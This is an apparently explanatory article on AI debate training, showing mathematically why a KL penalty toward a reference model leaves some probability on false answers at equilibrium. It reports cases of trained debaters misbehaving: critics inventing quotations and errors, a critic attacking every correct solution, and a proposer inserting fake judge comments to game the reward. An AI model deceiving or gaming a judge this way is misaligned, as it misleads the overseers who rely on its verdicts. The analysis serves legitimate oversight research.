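# Residual lying in debate training with a KL penalty: why some probability stays on false answers

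## Debate training and the penalty for leaving a reference model

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters answer a question and argue about it in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model, often a weaker one. Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. Its proponents hope that honest answers will be the best way to win. However, developers who train language models with rewards often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. In debate, this penalty works against honesty because the starting model gives some wrong answers, and moving away from them increases the penalty.

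### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as choosing the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. After training, the system can give its answer without the argument, so training mainly has to get the opening answer right.

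"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the debaters still disagree, not every argument for either place. The paper compares this with Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

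The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. In their small test, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The experimenters had assigned the liar its role, but in the game they proposed, neither debater has to lie and both may defend the same answer.

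### Why an honest equilibrium is the aim

Debate is a zero-sum game: what one player gains, the other loses. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer. When the debaters disagree, the judge picks the true answer 80% of the time. When they agree, each wins half the time. The table gives debater A's chance of winning, and B wins the rest.

| | B answers truthfully | B answers falsely |
|---|---|---|
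| **A answers truthfully** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **A answers falsely** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

(The two chances add up to one rather than zero. Subtracting a half from each makes the game strictly zero-sum and changes nothing about how to play it.)

A pure strategy always picks the same answer, while a mixed strategy picks among answers with fixed probabilities, for example the truth nine times in ten. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Here the only equilibrium is for both debaters to always tell the truth. Against a truthful opponent, a debater that lies one time in ten wins 47% of its debates instead of 50%, and one that always lies wins 20%.

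Without a penalty, the equilibrium depends only on which side the judge tends to favor, not on how strongly. The judge in this example gets a fifth of the contested debates wrong, yet both debaters always tell the truth at equilibrium. They would do the same if the judge sided with the truth 51% of the time, but at 49% they would always lie.

Researchers are interested in equilibria because self-play should settle close to one, if it settles anywhere. In self-play, a model trains against itself and each side learns to do better against the other, without anyone having to know the right answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) made honesty at equilibrium a formal requirement on any debate protocol,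 meaning that no dishonest answer may earn a higher reward when both debaters play their best strategies.

Irving and colleagues also recognized that no practical system plays optimally, so the behavior of debaters near the equilibrium matters. They could only hope that such debaters would still try to be honest. The penalty causes a separate problem by moving the equilibrium itself, so even perfect training would stop short of complete honesty.

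### Two answers, or a proposer and a critic

In the 2018 game both debaters choose answers, but in much recent work a proposer answers the question and a critic attacks the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

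Only the proposer chooses an answer in this game. The critic is rewarded when the solution is rejected, even if the solution is correct, so it gains nothing by admitting that a correct solution is right. Kenton and colleagues saw the effect of this in training. Their default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that, on code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge was alone.

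The reasoning behind the payoff table also applies to the proposer. Its incentive to answer truthfully depends on how much more often the judge accepts a true answer than a false one after hearing the critic. If the judge accepts 70% of true answers and 40% of false ones, the proposer gains 0.3 by being right, the same as a debater in the table. If the critic wins nearly every time, the proposer gets almost no reward whether its answer is true or false, so it has little incentive to answer truthfully.

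### What counts as a lie

In ordinary speech, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Debate theory often uses a simpler standard. Buhl and colleagues "define honesty as outputting correct answers", so a lie is any false answer, whether it comes from deceit or error. This standard suits the game because the judge can see what a debater writes but not what it believes. Two debaters who give the same wrong answer with the same arguments get the same reward, even if one is mistaken and the other is lying in the ordinary sense.

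Deliberate falsehoods and failed calculations both occur in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. At its best, their debate-trained proposer answered 74.7% of the validation problems correctly. A comparison model trained directly on whether its answers matched the answer key reached 77.3%, which suggests that most of the proposer's errors came from mathematics it could not do. In other runs, they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers on purpose. It sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training on the judge's verdicts raised its accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction. The game did not distinguish between the two kinds of error, because both produced final answers that did not match the key.

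The definition covers only false answers to the question, so it leaves out deception in the arguments. For example, with a weakened judge, the critic in these experiments often invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. A debater's actions are its answers, so in game-theoretic terms a language model always plays a mixed strategy, even if one answer has nearly all the probability. Training compares the current model with a fixed reference policy, which is usually the model that training started from.

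Developers make this comparison because judges and reward models can be fooled. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) write that when training only maximizes reward, the model can exploit flaws in the reward, produce degenerate output, or collapse onto a few responses. A penalty for leaving the reference policy helps preserve fluency and variety. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems that learn from human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped it.

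The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy μ it is

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / μ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The trained policy supplies the weights, so the penalty falls hardest on answers that the trained policy gives often and the reference policy gives rarely.

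Take a reference policy that gives the true answer with probability 0.7 and the false one with probability 0.3. Suppose training brings the false answer down to 0.05. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.95 · log(0.95/0.7) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.3), or about 0.290 − 0.090 = 0.20. Going further costs more:

| Probability of the false answer | KL divergence | Cost of each percentage point removed since the row above |
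|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | – |
| 5% | 0.201 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.309 | 0.027 |
| 0% | 0.357 | 0.048 |

In this example, the KL penalty for complete honesty is finite, but the last percentage point of honesty adds about six times as much to the penalty as a typical point among the first twenty-five.

A language model used as the reference policy gives every false answer some probability, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. If it gave false answers no probability, any false answer would make the divergence infinite, and the penalty itself would rule out lying. A policy that gives every possible answer a probability above zero has full support. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that every standard model that writes text one token, or fragment of text, at a time has this property. The probability of any particular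 text can still be "astronomically small", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. But honesty depends on the total probability of every wording of every wrong answer, which can be large even when each text is very unlikely.

The coefficient on the penalty is called the temperature, written τ. A higher temperature keeps the debater closer to the reference policy. This differs from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a finished model chooses its words. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied the penalty to a game between two language-model policies in which a preference model compares their responses. They worked on text summarization, and their players do not argue, but the game has the same structure as a debate with only opening answers. Each player's payoff is its chance of winning, minus τ times its own divergence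 from the reference policy, plus τ times its opponent's. The last term does not affect a player's choices because the player cannot influence its opponent's divergence. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any such preference model. An equilibrium of a game with this penalty is called a regularized equilibrium.

In this example, the honest debaters in the payoff table both start from the 70–30 reference policy, with a temperature of 0.1. Each percentage point of probability that a debater moves from the false answer to the true one raises its chance of winning by 0.003, whatever its opponent does. Over the first 25 points, the penalty grows by an average of only 0.0008 per point, so moving them raises the debater's payoff. The last point adds 0.0048 to the penalty, which is more than the debater gains, so a debater that lies 1% of the time would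 lower its payoff by becoming completely honest. At the regularized equilibrium, where neither debater can raise its payoff by changing its policy, each gives the false answer about 2% of the time, although the judge favors the truth as strongly as before.

When the reference policy has full support, a debate with a KL penalty has an equilibrium that keeps some probability on false answers. The temperature, the judge's margin in favor of the truth, and the odds of a false answer under the reference policy determine how much. This claim follows from applying established mathematics of penalized games to debate, but no published debate experiment appears to have tested it directly.

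## Why the equilibrium never rules out false answers

Under a KL penalty, a debater's best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's chance of winning. This factor is always positive, so any false answer that the reference policy might give keeps some probability after training, and that probability is easy to calculate.

### The best reply to an opponent

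Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that if both sides argue as well as possible, each pair of answers has a fixed expected result, so the argument over each pair can be replaced by one entry in a payoff table. The table is symmetric if the debaters speak in random order and the judge treats them alike. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes two earlier studies that also gave debate a fixed payoff table and assumed that the equilibrium answer is correct. With a KL penalty, this assumption fails even if the table gives true answers much higher payoffs.

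Hold debater B's policy fixed. For each answer y that debater A could give, let w(y) be A's chance of winning with it, averaged over B's answers. If A plays the policy π and the reference policy is μ, A's payoff is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · w(y) − τ · KL(π‖μ).

The policy that maximizes this payoff is

π\*(y) = μ(y) · exp(w(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and in reinforcement learning its usual name is the softmax policy, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

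A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) works by rewriting the payoff. Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* gives

w(y) = τ · log[π\*(y)/μ(y)] + τ · log Z.

Putting this into the payoff in place of w(y) makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy A could choose. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only best reply.

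By the last equation, a player that departs from its best reply loses exactly τ times the KL divergence of its strategy from that reply. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves the same identity for two-player zero-sum games with KL penalties.

The formula describes the best reply to an opponent whose policy is fixed. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the full game both players adjust at once. Each player's chances of winning depend on the other's policy. At a regularized equilibrium each policy is the best reply to the other, so both have the exponential form.

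### Why no answer drops to zero

With a KL penalty, the best reply to any opponent multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero. So if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the best reply does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) states this as a theorem about a different game, in which one model writes faulty reasoning steps and another tries to detect them. The property is useful in that game because it keeps the first model from settling on a few kinds of error. In debate, it means that false answers keep some probability.

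The incentive behind the theorem is easiest to see near complete honesty. Take a question with one true and one false answer, and a debater that gives the false one with a small probability q. Moving a little more probability to the false answer has two effects. The debater wins less often, at a constant rate equal to the margin m, which is how much higher its chance of winning is with the true answer. It also moves back toward the reference policy, which reduces the penalty at the rate

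τ · log[ρ · (1 − q)/q],

where ρ is the reference odds, the reference probability of the false answer divided by that of the true one. As q approaches zero, this rate grows without limit.

The next table uses a margin of 0.3, a temperature of 0.1 and a reference policy that lies 20% of the time.

| Probability of the false answer | Penalty saved per unit of probability moved to it | Chance of winning lost per unit |
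|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1.2% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001% | 1.24 | 0.30 |

A debater that lies 10% of the time gains by lying less, and one that lies 0.1% of the time gains by lying more. The equilibrium is at about 1.2%. A better judge would lower this rate, but no judge could reduce it to zero. The chance of winning can differ by at most one between two answers, while the marginal reduction in the KL penalty from lying more often grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

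The incentive to keep some lies is weak, though. By Zhang and colleagues' identity, a debater that dropped its last 1.2% of lies would lose only 0.0012 in payoff, equivalent to about an eighth of a percentage point in its chance of winning. If it stayed at the reference policy, it would lose 0.039, about thirty times as much. Real training is noisy, and a run could easily end with somewhat more or less lying than at equilibrium without much effect on the reward.

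### Why there is only one equilibrium

The regularized debate game has only one equilibrium, because the uniqueness proof of Munos and colleagues carries over to debate. If there were several, one of them might be much more honest than the others, and the outcome would depend on where training began.

A standard minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium because the game is zero-sum and each debater's payoff is concave in its own policy. The chance of winning is linear in that policy, and subtracting the KL penalty makes the payoff curve downward.

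To prove uniqueness, suppose that there were two equilibria. The debaters play π₁ and π₁′ in one of them and π₂ and π₂′ in the other. At an equilibrium no debater can gain by starting to move elsewhere. So if both debaters started to move from each equilibrium toward the other, the payoffs they lost in these moves would add up to zero or more. Munos and colleagues calculate this sum directly. The parts that come from winning and losing cancel, because whatever one debater gains the other loses. Only the penalties remain, and the sum is

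−τ · [KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) + KL(π₁′‖π₂′) + KL(π₂′‖π₁′)].

This is negative unless the two equilibria are identical, so there can be only one.

Mathematicians call a game strongly monotone if this sum is negative and its absolute value is at least some fixed multiple of the squared distance between the two pairs of policies. The KL penalty makes the game strongly monotone, with a multiple that grows with τ. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) explains that a zero-sum game without a penalty is monotone but not strongly monotone, so it can have many equilibria. For example, if the judge ignores the debate and flips a coin, nothing the debaters do affects their chances, so every pair of policies is an equilibrium. Adding even a tiny KL penalty leaves only one equilibrium, in which both debaters copy the reference policy.

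The proof requires a finite set of answers, a positive temperature for each debater, a reference policy with full support, and two rewards that add up to a constant. (If the reference policy excludes some answers, the proof still works for those that remain.) If a developer instead rewarded both debaters whenever their answers matched, then with an even reference policy and a temperature of 0.1, there would be one equilibrium in which both almost always tell the truth and another in which both almost always lie. Each debater's payoff would still be concave in its own policy. Juneja and colleagues infer uniqueness from that kind of concavity in a game whose rewards do not add up to a constant, but this example shows that the inference does not hold in general.

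If both debaters have the same reference policy and temperature, they also have the same policy at equilibrium. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves this by showing that if their policies differed, swapping them would give a second equilibrium, when only one can exist.

Strong monotonicity also helps training converge. Without a penalty, classic results guarantee only that the average of the policies during training approaches an equilibrium, while the current policy may keep circling around it. Munos and colleagues proposed a learning rule called Nash-MD, in which the model plays against a blend of its current policy and the reference policy, and proved that the current policy itself converges. After T updates, the KL divergence between it and the regularized equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Halving the temperature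 τ quadruples this bound, so a weaker penalty may require more training. The proof assumes that the model stores a separate probability for every answer, which a neural network does not do.

Yu and colleagues point out that the equilibrium reached in training may not be an equilibrium of the original game, so an opponent without a penalty may be able to exploit it. In the example above, an always honest opponent would gain only a small advantage, winning about 50.4% of debates against the debater that lies 1.2% of the time.

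These results assume that the debaters choose their answers at the same time, but a critic who responds to a proposer sees the proposer's answer before replying. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, study zero-sum games in which the second player sees the first player's choice. They use these games to search for comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, but their theorem covers any payoff. With positive temperatures and full-support reference policies, the equilibrium exists, is unique and again has an exponential form.

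The critic gives more probability to the attacks that succeed most often. For each answer, the theorem uses the highest payoff the critic can achieve against it after subtracting the critic's penalty. The proposer shifts probability toward answers for which this payoff is low. If false answers are easier to attack, the proposer gives them less often, but their probability always stays above zero.

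### The odds of a false answer

The number Z in the best reply depends on every possible answer, which makes it hard to calculate for a language model. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare the outputs that a trained model should produce. For a false and a true answer in a debate, the ratio is

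π\*(false)/π\*(true) = [μ(false)/μ(true)] · exp([w(false) − w(true)]/τ).

The first factor on the right is the reference odds ρ, and w(true) − w(false) is the margin m. So

**odds of lying = ρ · exp(−m/τ).**

If the odds of a false answer are r, its probability is r/(1 + r), which is the residue. The formula also holds for a question with many possible answers, as long as all the true answers are equally persuasive and all the false ones are equally persuasive. In that case, ρ compares the total probabilities of the two groups. If some false answers are more persuasive than others, each has its own margin.

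The probability left on false answers depends on the margin and the temperature τ only through their ratio. If a developer doubles the reward, which doubles the margin, and also doubles τ, that probability stays the same. Someone who knows only the temperature can therefore infer little about how often a debater will lie.

GX-Chen and colleagues studied why trained models lose variety, and two of their observations apply directly to debate. First, equal steps in reward multiply the odds between two answers by equal factors, so a modest margin can make a false answer very rare when the temperature τ is small. Second, two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the temperature. So if the judge cannot tell a lie from the truth, weakening the penalty does not make the lie any less common.

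### Reading the formula as Bayesian updating

The formula for lying has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio that measures how strongly the evidence favors one side. Here the reference odds are the prior odds, and exp(−m/τ) is the likelihood ratio. The debater in the earlier example starts at odds of 1 to 4 for the false answer. A margin of 0.3 at a temperature of 0.1 favors the truth by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the resulting odds are about 1 to 80.

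*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the connection for language models in general. The original model is the prior, the evidence is the assumption that the model is behaving optimally, and training with a KL penalty approximates the updated distribution. That paper sets the temperature τ to one by absorbing it into the reward, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence with τ written out. The log-likelihood is the reward divided by τ, up to a constant, so a strong penalty produces only a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes.

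On this reading, false answers keep some probability because the margin provides only finite evidence, and finite evidence cannot reduce a positive prior probability to zero.

The analogy can mislead in two ways. First, the evidence consists of the judge's verdicts, which support a lie whenever the judge tends to favor it. Second, the penalty always compares the debater with the same reference policy, so further training brings it closer to the result of a single update. A person watching independent debates would instead grow more certain with each one. A developer can strengthen the debater's update only by raising the margin or lowering the temperature.

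### The symmetric two-answer game

In general, the margin depends on how often the opponent lies, so the two debaters' policies have to be found together. The simplest debate avoids this complication. Suppose the judge picks the truth over the lie with probability p and gives equal answers an even chance. If the opponent lies with probability q, a debater's chances of winning are

- with the true answer: (1 − q) · ½ + q · p
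- with the false answer: (1 − q) · (1 − p) + q · ½

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − q)(p − ½) + q(p − ½), which is simply p − ½. The margin is the same whatever the opponent does, and the odds of lying at equilibrium are

ρ · exp(−(p − ½)/τ).

When p = 0.8, the margin is 0.3. If the reference policy lies 20% of the time, ρ is 0.25, and the residue varies with the temperature as follows.

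| Temperature τ | Strength of evidence m/τ | Probability of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| extremely large | close to 0 | close to 20% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 15.6% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 0.02 | 15 | about 1 in 13 million |

At very high temperatures, the debater stays close to the reference policy. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the residue, and the debater's policy approaches the honest equilibrium of the unpenalized game. Cutting the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 makes lies about twenty times rarer, so whether the residue matters in practice depends heavily on the temperatures developers use.

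A lower temperature reduces the residue only if the judge favors the truth. If the judge picks the true answer 45% of the time, the residue is 29% at a temperature of 0.1 and 40% at 0.05, compared with 20% in the reference policy, and it approaches 100% as the penalty disappears. If the judge picks the true answer exactly 50% of the time, the residue stays at 20% at every temperature.

Even with a perfect judge, some lying remains. If the truth beats a lie every time, the margin is only 0.5, because against a truthful opponent a truthful debater wins half its debates and a lying one wins none. At a temperature of 0.1, each debater then lies about 0.17% of the time.

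Without the penalty, honesty is a dominant strategy in this game whenever p is above one half, meaning that it is the better choice against every opponent. Designers of debate protocols aim for this in much more complicated debates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that makes honesty dominant on each individual question, whereas an earlier protocol guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy had some counterstrategy that would beat it. Dominance holds even against clever opponents, but it ensures only that the margin is positive. With a KL penalty, a positive margin makes lies rarer than in the reference policy but does not eliminate them.

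If a trained debater answers without a debate, 1.2% of its answers are false at a temperature of 0.1. Holding a debate and returning the winner's answer lowers this to about 0.5%, because when one debater lies, the other usually doesn't, and the judge then catches the lie four times in five.

Kovařík and Carey define two standards for such a system at ordinary equilibria. A debate is truth-promoting in the worst case if optimal play can never produce a wrong winning answer, and truth-promoting in expectation if the average error is zero. Each standard has a looser version that tolerates a small error. At a regularized equilibrium, the worst-case standard fails at every positive temperature, because both debaters will occasionally lie at once and even a perfect judge must then choose a false answer. The average error can still be tiny, so the debate can still meet the looser standard in expectation.

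### If the reference policy rules out an answer

Everything so far assumes that the reference policy gives false answers some probability. If it gives a false answer zero probability, the penalty for giving that answer any probability is infinite. The reference odds are then zero, so the formula correctly gives a residue of zero. Zhang and colleagues define their policies to give probability only to answers that have nonzero probability under the reference policy.

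An answer with a tiny reference probability behaves almost the same way. Chen and colleagues note that such an action keeps a negligible probability however valuable it seems. They count this as a benefit because they study learning from a fixed set of recorded games, where estimates for rarely seen actions are unreliable. In debate, the same effect would protect against a strange lie that happens to fool the judge, but it would also keep a true answer improbable if the reference policy almost never gives it. If the reference policy gave the truth zero probability, the debaters could never learn to tell it.

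A developer could in principle use this property to get rid of lies by removing every false answer from the reference policy. But they would need to know in advance which answers are false, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows that.

### Comparison with games in which players make mistakes

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to model games in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. In its standard version, players choose every option with nonzero probability, and a mistake becomes exponentially less likely as the payoff lost by making it increases. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the equilibrium that Munos and colleagues studied as a quantal response equilibrium of the penalized game.

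The economic models use nearly the same mathematics as debate with a KL penalty, but they are usually interpreted differently. In those models, players fall short of the best choice because of noise or limited attention, and more careful players would make fewer mistakes. A debater with a KL penalty is not making a mistake in this sense when it occasionally lies, because the policy that maximizes its payoff includes some lying. Better optimization would bring the debater closer to that policy, so it would still lie occasionally.

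The other difference is that the standard economic version treats all options equally before payoffs come in, which corresponds to a uniform reference policy. With a margin of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.1, a debater with a uniform reference policy would lie 4.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the reference policy lies 20% of the time. Nayak, Yang and colleagues describe a non-uniform reference policy as prior knowledge about which actions are good in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*. A language model's prior knowledge also includes errors, so a lie that often loses debates can still be more common after training than a more persuasive one if the reference model gave it much more often.

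## What sets the judge's margin in favor of truth

The odds of lying depend exponentially on the margin, so small changes in the margin have large effects. At a temperature of 0.1, reducing the margin by 0.23 makes false answers about ten times as common. The judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the margin, which depends as much on what the debaters can argue as on the judge.

### Margin and accuracy

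In the game with two debaters, the margin is the judge's accuracy in contested debates minus one half, so it rises with accuracy. With a proposer and a critic, the margin is the share of true answers that the judge accepts minus the share of false answers that it accepts, so a more accurate judge can have a smaller margin. The following example compares two judges when the proposer is right 90% of the time.

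| Judge | Accepts true answers | Accepts false answers | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 63% | 0.5 |

The lenient judge is usually right only because the proposer is usually right, and it gives the proposer no reason to avoid false answers. The strict judge makes many more mistakes, but at a temperature of 0.1 it cuts the proposer's odds of lying by a factor of about 150.

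Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts match the answer key. The coefficient equals the margin multiplied by √[a(1 − a)/(v(1 − v))], where a is the share of proposals that are correct and v is the share the judge accepts. It therefore has the same sign as the margin, and the two are close when a and v are similar. When they trained a proposer without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the proposer's reward rose. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, which suggests that the margin did too.

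### A critic that wins too often

A judge can reject most correct answers and still leave a margin in their favor. This may have happened in an experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In the shorter debates, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The longer debates added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic and another directly on the answer key.

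The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. Both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the answer key. But after about 50 steps of training on the longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed at first that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Using a stronger judge slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it.

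The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, possibly because the judge's margin stayed positive. Suppose that 80% of the proposer's solutions are correct, and that the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 25% and of incorrect ones from 40% to 5%. The judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 39%, which is below chance, and the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, a margin of 0.2 still makes the ratio of lies to true answers about seven times lower than in the reference policy.

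Wells and colleagues' training method also responds only to differences between rewards. For each question, the proposer wrote eight solutions, and the algorithm subtracted their average reward from each one's reward. A critic that lowers all eight rewards by the same amount therefore does not affect the proposer's training signal.

This explanation is still a conjecture, and accuracy may have risen for other reasons. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and that Wells and colleagues had weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement could have come from the model learning to finish within that limit. The published curves also come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic.

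Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their runs, in which they weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed it, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. But the margin can never exceed the share of true answers that the judge accepts, so a judge that accepts only 5% of them leaves a margin of at most 0.05.

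### When some lies are more persuasive than others

So far every false answer has had the same margin. In practice some fool the judge more easily than others. Suppose that lies of kind i make up a share sᵢ of the reference policy's false answers and have a margin mᵢ. The total odds of lying are then

ρ · Σ sᵢ · exp(−mᵢ/τ),

which is what they would be if every lie had the margin

m_eff = −τ · log Σ sᵢ · exp(−mᵢ/τ).

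This effective margin is never larger than the average margin, because the exponential gives the most weight to the lies the judge scores highest.

Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's lies have a margin of 0.3, while the other 1% do as well with the judge as the truth does and so have a margin of zero. The average margin is 0.297. At a temperature of 0.05, the effective margin is about 0.22, and the odds of lying are nearly five times what they would be if every lie had the average margin. The next table assumes that the reference policy lies 20% of the time.

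| Temperature | Effective margin | Probability of a false answer | Share of remaining lies with zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.283 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.219 | 0.31% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.25% | over 99.9% |

Below a temperature of 0.05, weakening the penalty further hardly reduces lying, because the ordinary lies have almost disappeared and the persuasive ones keep their reference odds. At a temperature of 0.02, about one answer in 400 is false, compared with one in 13 million if every lie had a margin of 0.3.

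If a lie makes up a share s of the reference policy's false answers, the effective margin is below that lie's own margin plus τ · log(1/s). A lie's rarity therefore does less to protect the margin as the temperature falls. The effective margin is also hard to measure, because rare lies can lower it. A developer who tested the judge on 50 random errors from the reference model would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the persuasive kind.

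True answers need the same kind of averaging, because some ways of presenting them are also more persuasive than others. In the runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues found that the proposer learned to insert comments posing as the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. This trick can be used with right or wrong answers, but it helps wrong ones more.

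For example, suppose a judge normally accepts 80% of true answers and 50% of false ones, but always accepts an answer that contains a certain trick. The reference policy uses the trick in 1% of its answers, true and false alike. At a temperature of 0.05, training raises that share to about 36% of true answers and more than 99% of false ones. The effective margin drops from 0.30 to 0.05, so a debater whose reference policy lies 20% of the time lies 8% of the time after training, instead of 0.06%.

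One such trick may work on many questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training with a critic seems to have removed the worst tricks. The proposer no longer posed as the judge late in training, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

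### The critic's own penalty

The margin also depends on how often the critic exposes false answers, and the critic has a KL penalty too. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of true answers, 20% of false answers when the critic exposes the error, and 70% of false answers when it doesn't. If the critic always exposed errors, the proposer's margin would be 0.60.

The reference policy, playing the critic, exposes 30% of false answers. Exposing one raises the critic's chance of winning by 0.5, so at a temperature of 0.25 the critic's best reply multiplies the odds that it exposes one by e², or about 7.4. The trained critic therefore exposes 76% of false answers. The judge accepts 32% of all false answers, and the proposer's margin is 0.48, compared with 0.60 if the critic never missed an error. If the proposer's reference policy lies 20% of the time, the trained proposer lies 3.5% of the time, compared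 with 2.2% against a critic that never missed an error.

This calculation subtracts only each player's own penalty from its reward. The version that Munos and colleagues used also adds the opponent's penalty, which matters when the critic sees the answer first. In this example, the critic's penalty for exposing so many errors is 0.11. The proposer would gain that amount whenever it lied, so its margin would shrink to 0.37.

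A lower temperature makes the critic more reliable. At 0.1, the critic exposes 98% of false answers and the margin rises to 0.59. But the penalty also discourages the critic from making baseless attacks, like those in Wells and colleagues' experiment. Suppose such an attack lowers the judge's chance of accepting a true answer from 90% to 40%, and the reference critic makes one against 5% of true answers. If everything else stays the same, the margin then falls as the penalty weakens.

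| Temperature | Judge accepts true answers | Judge accepts false answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76% | 32% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 21% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |

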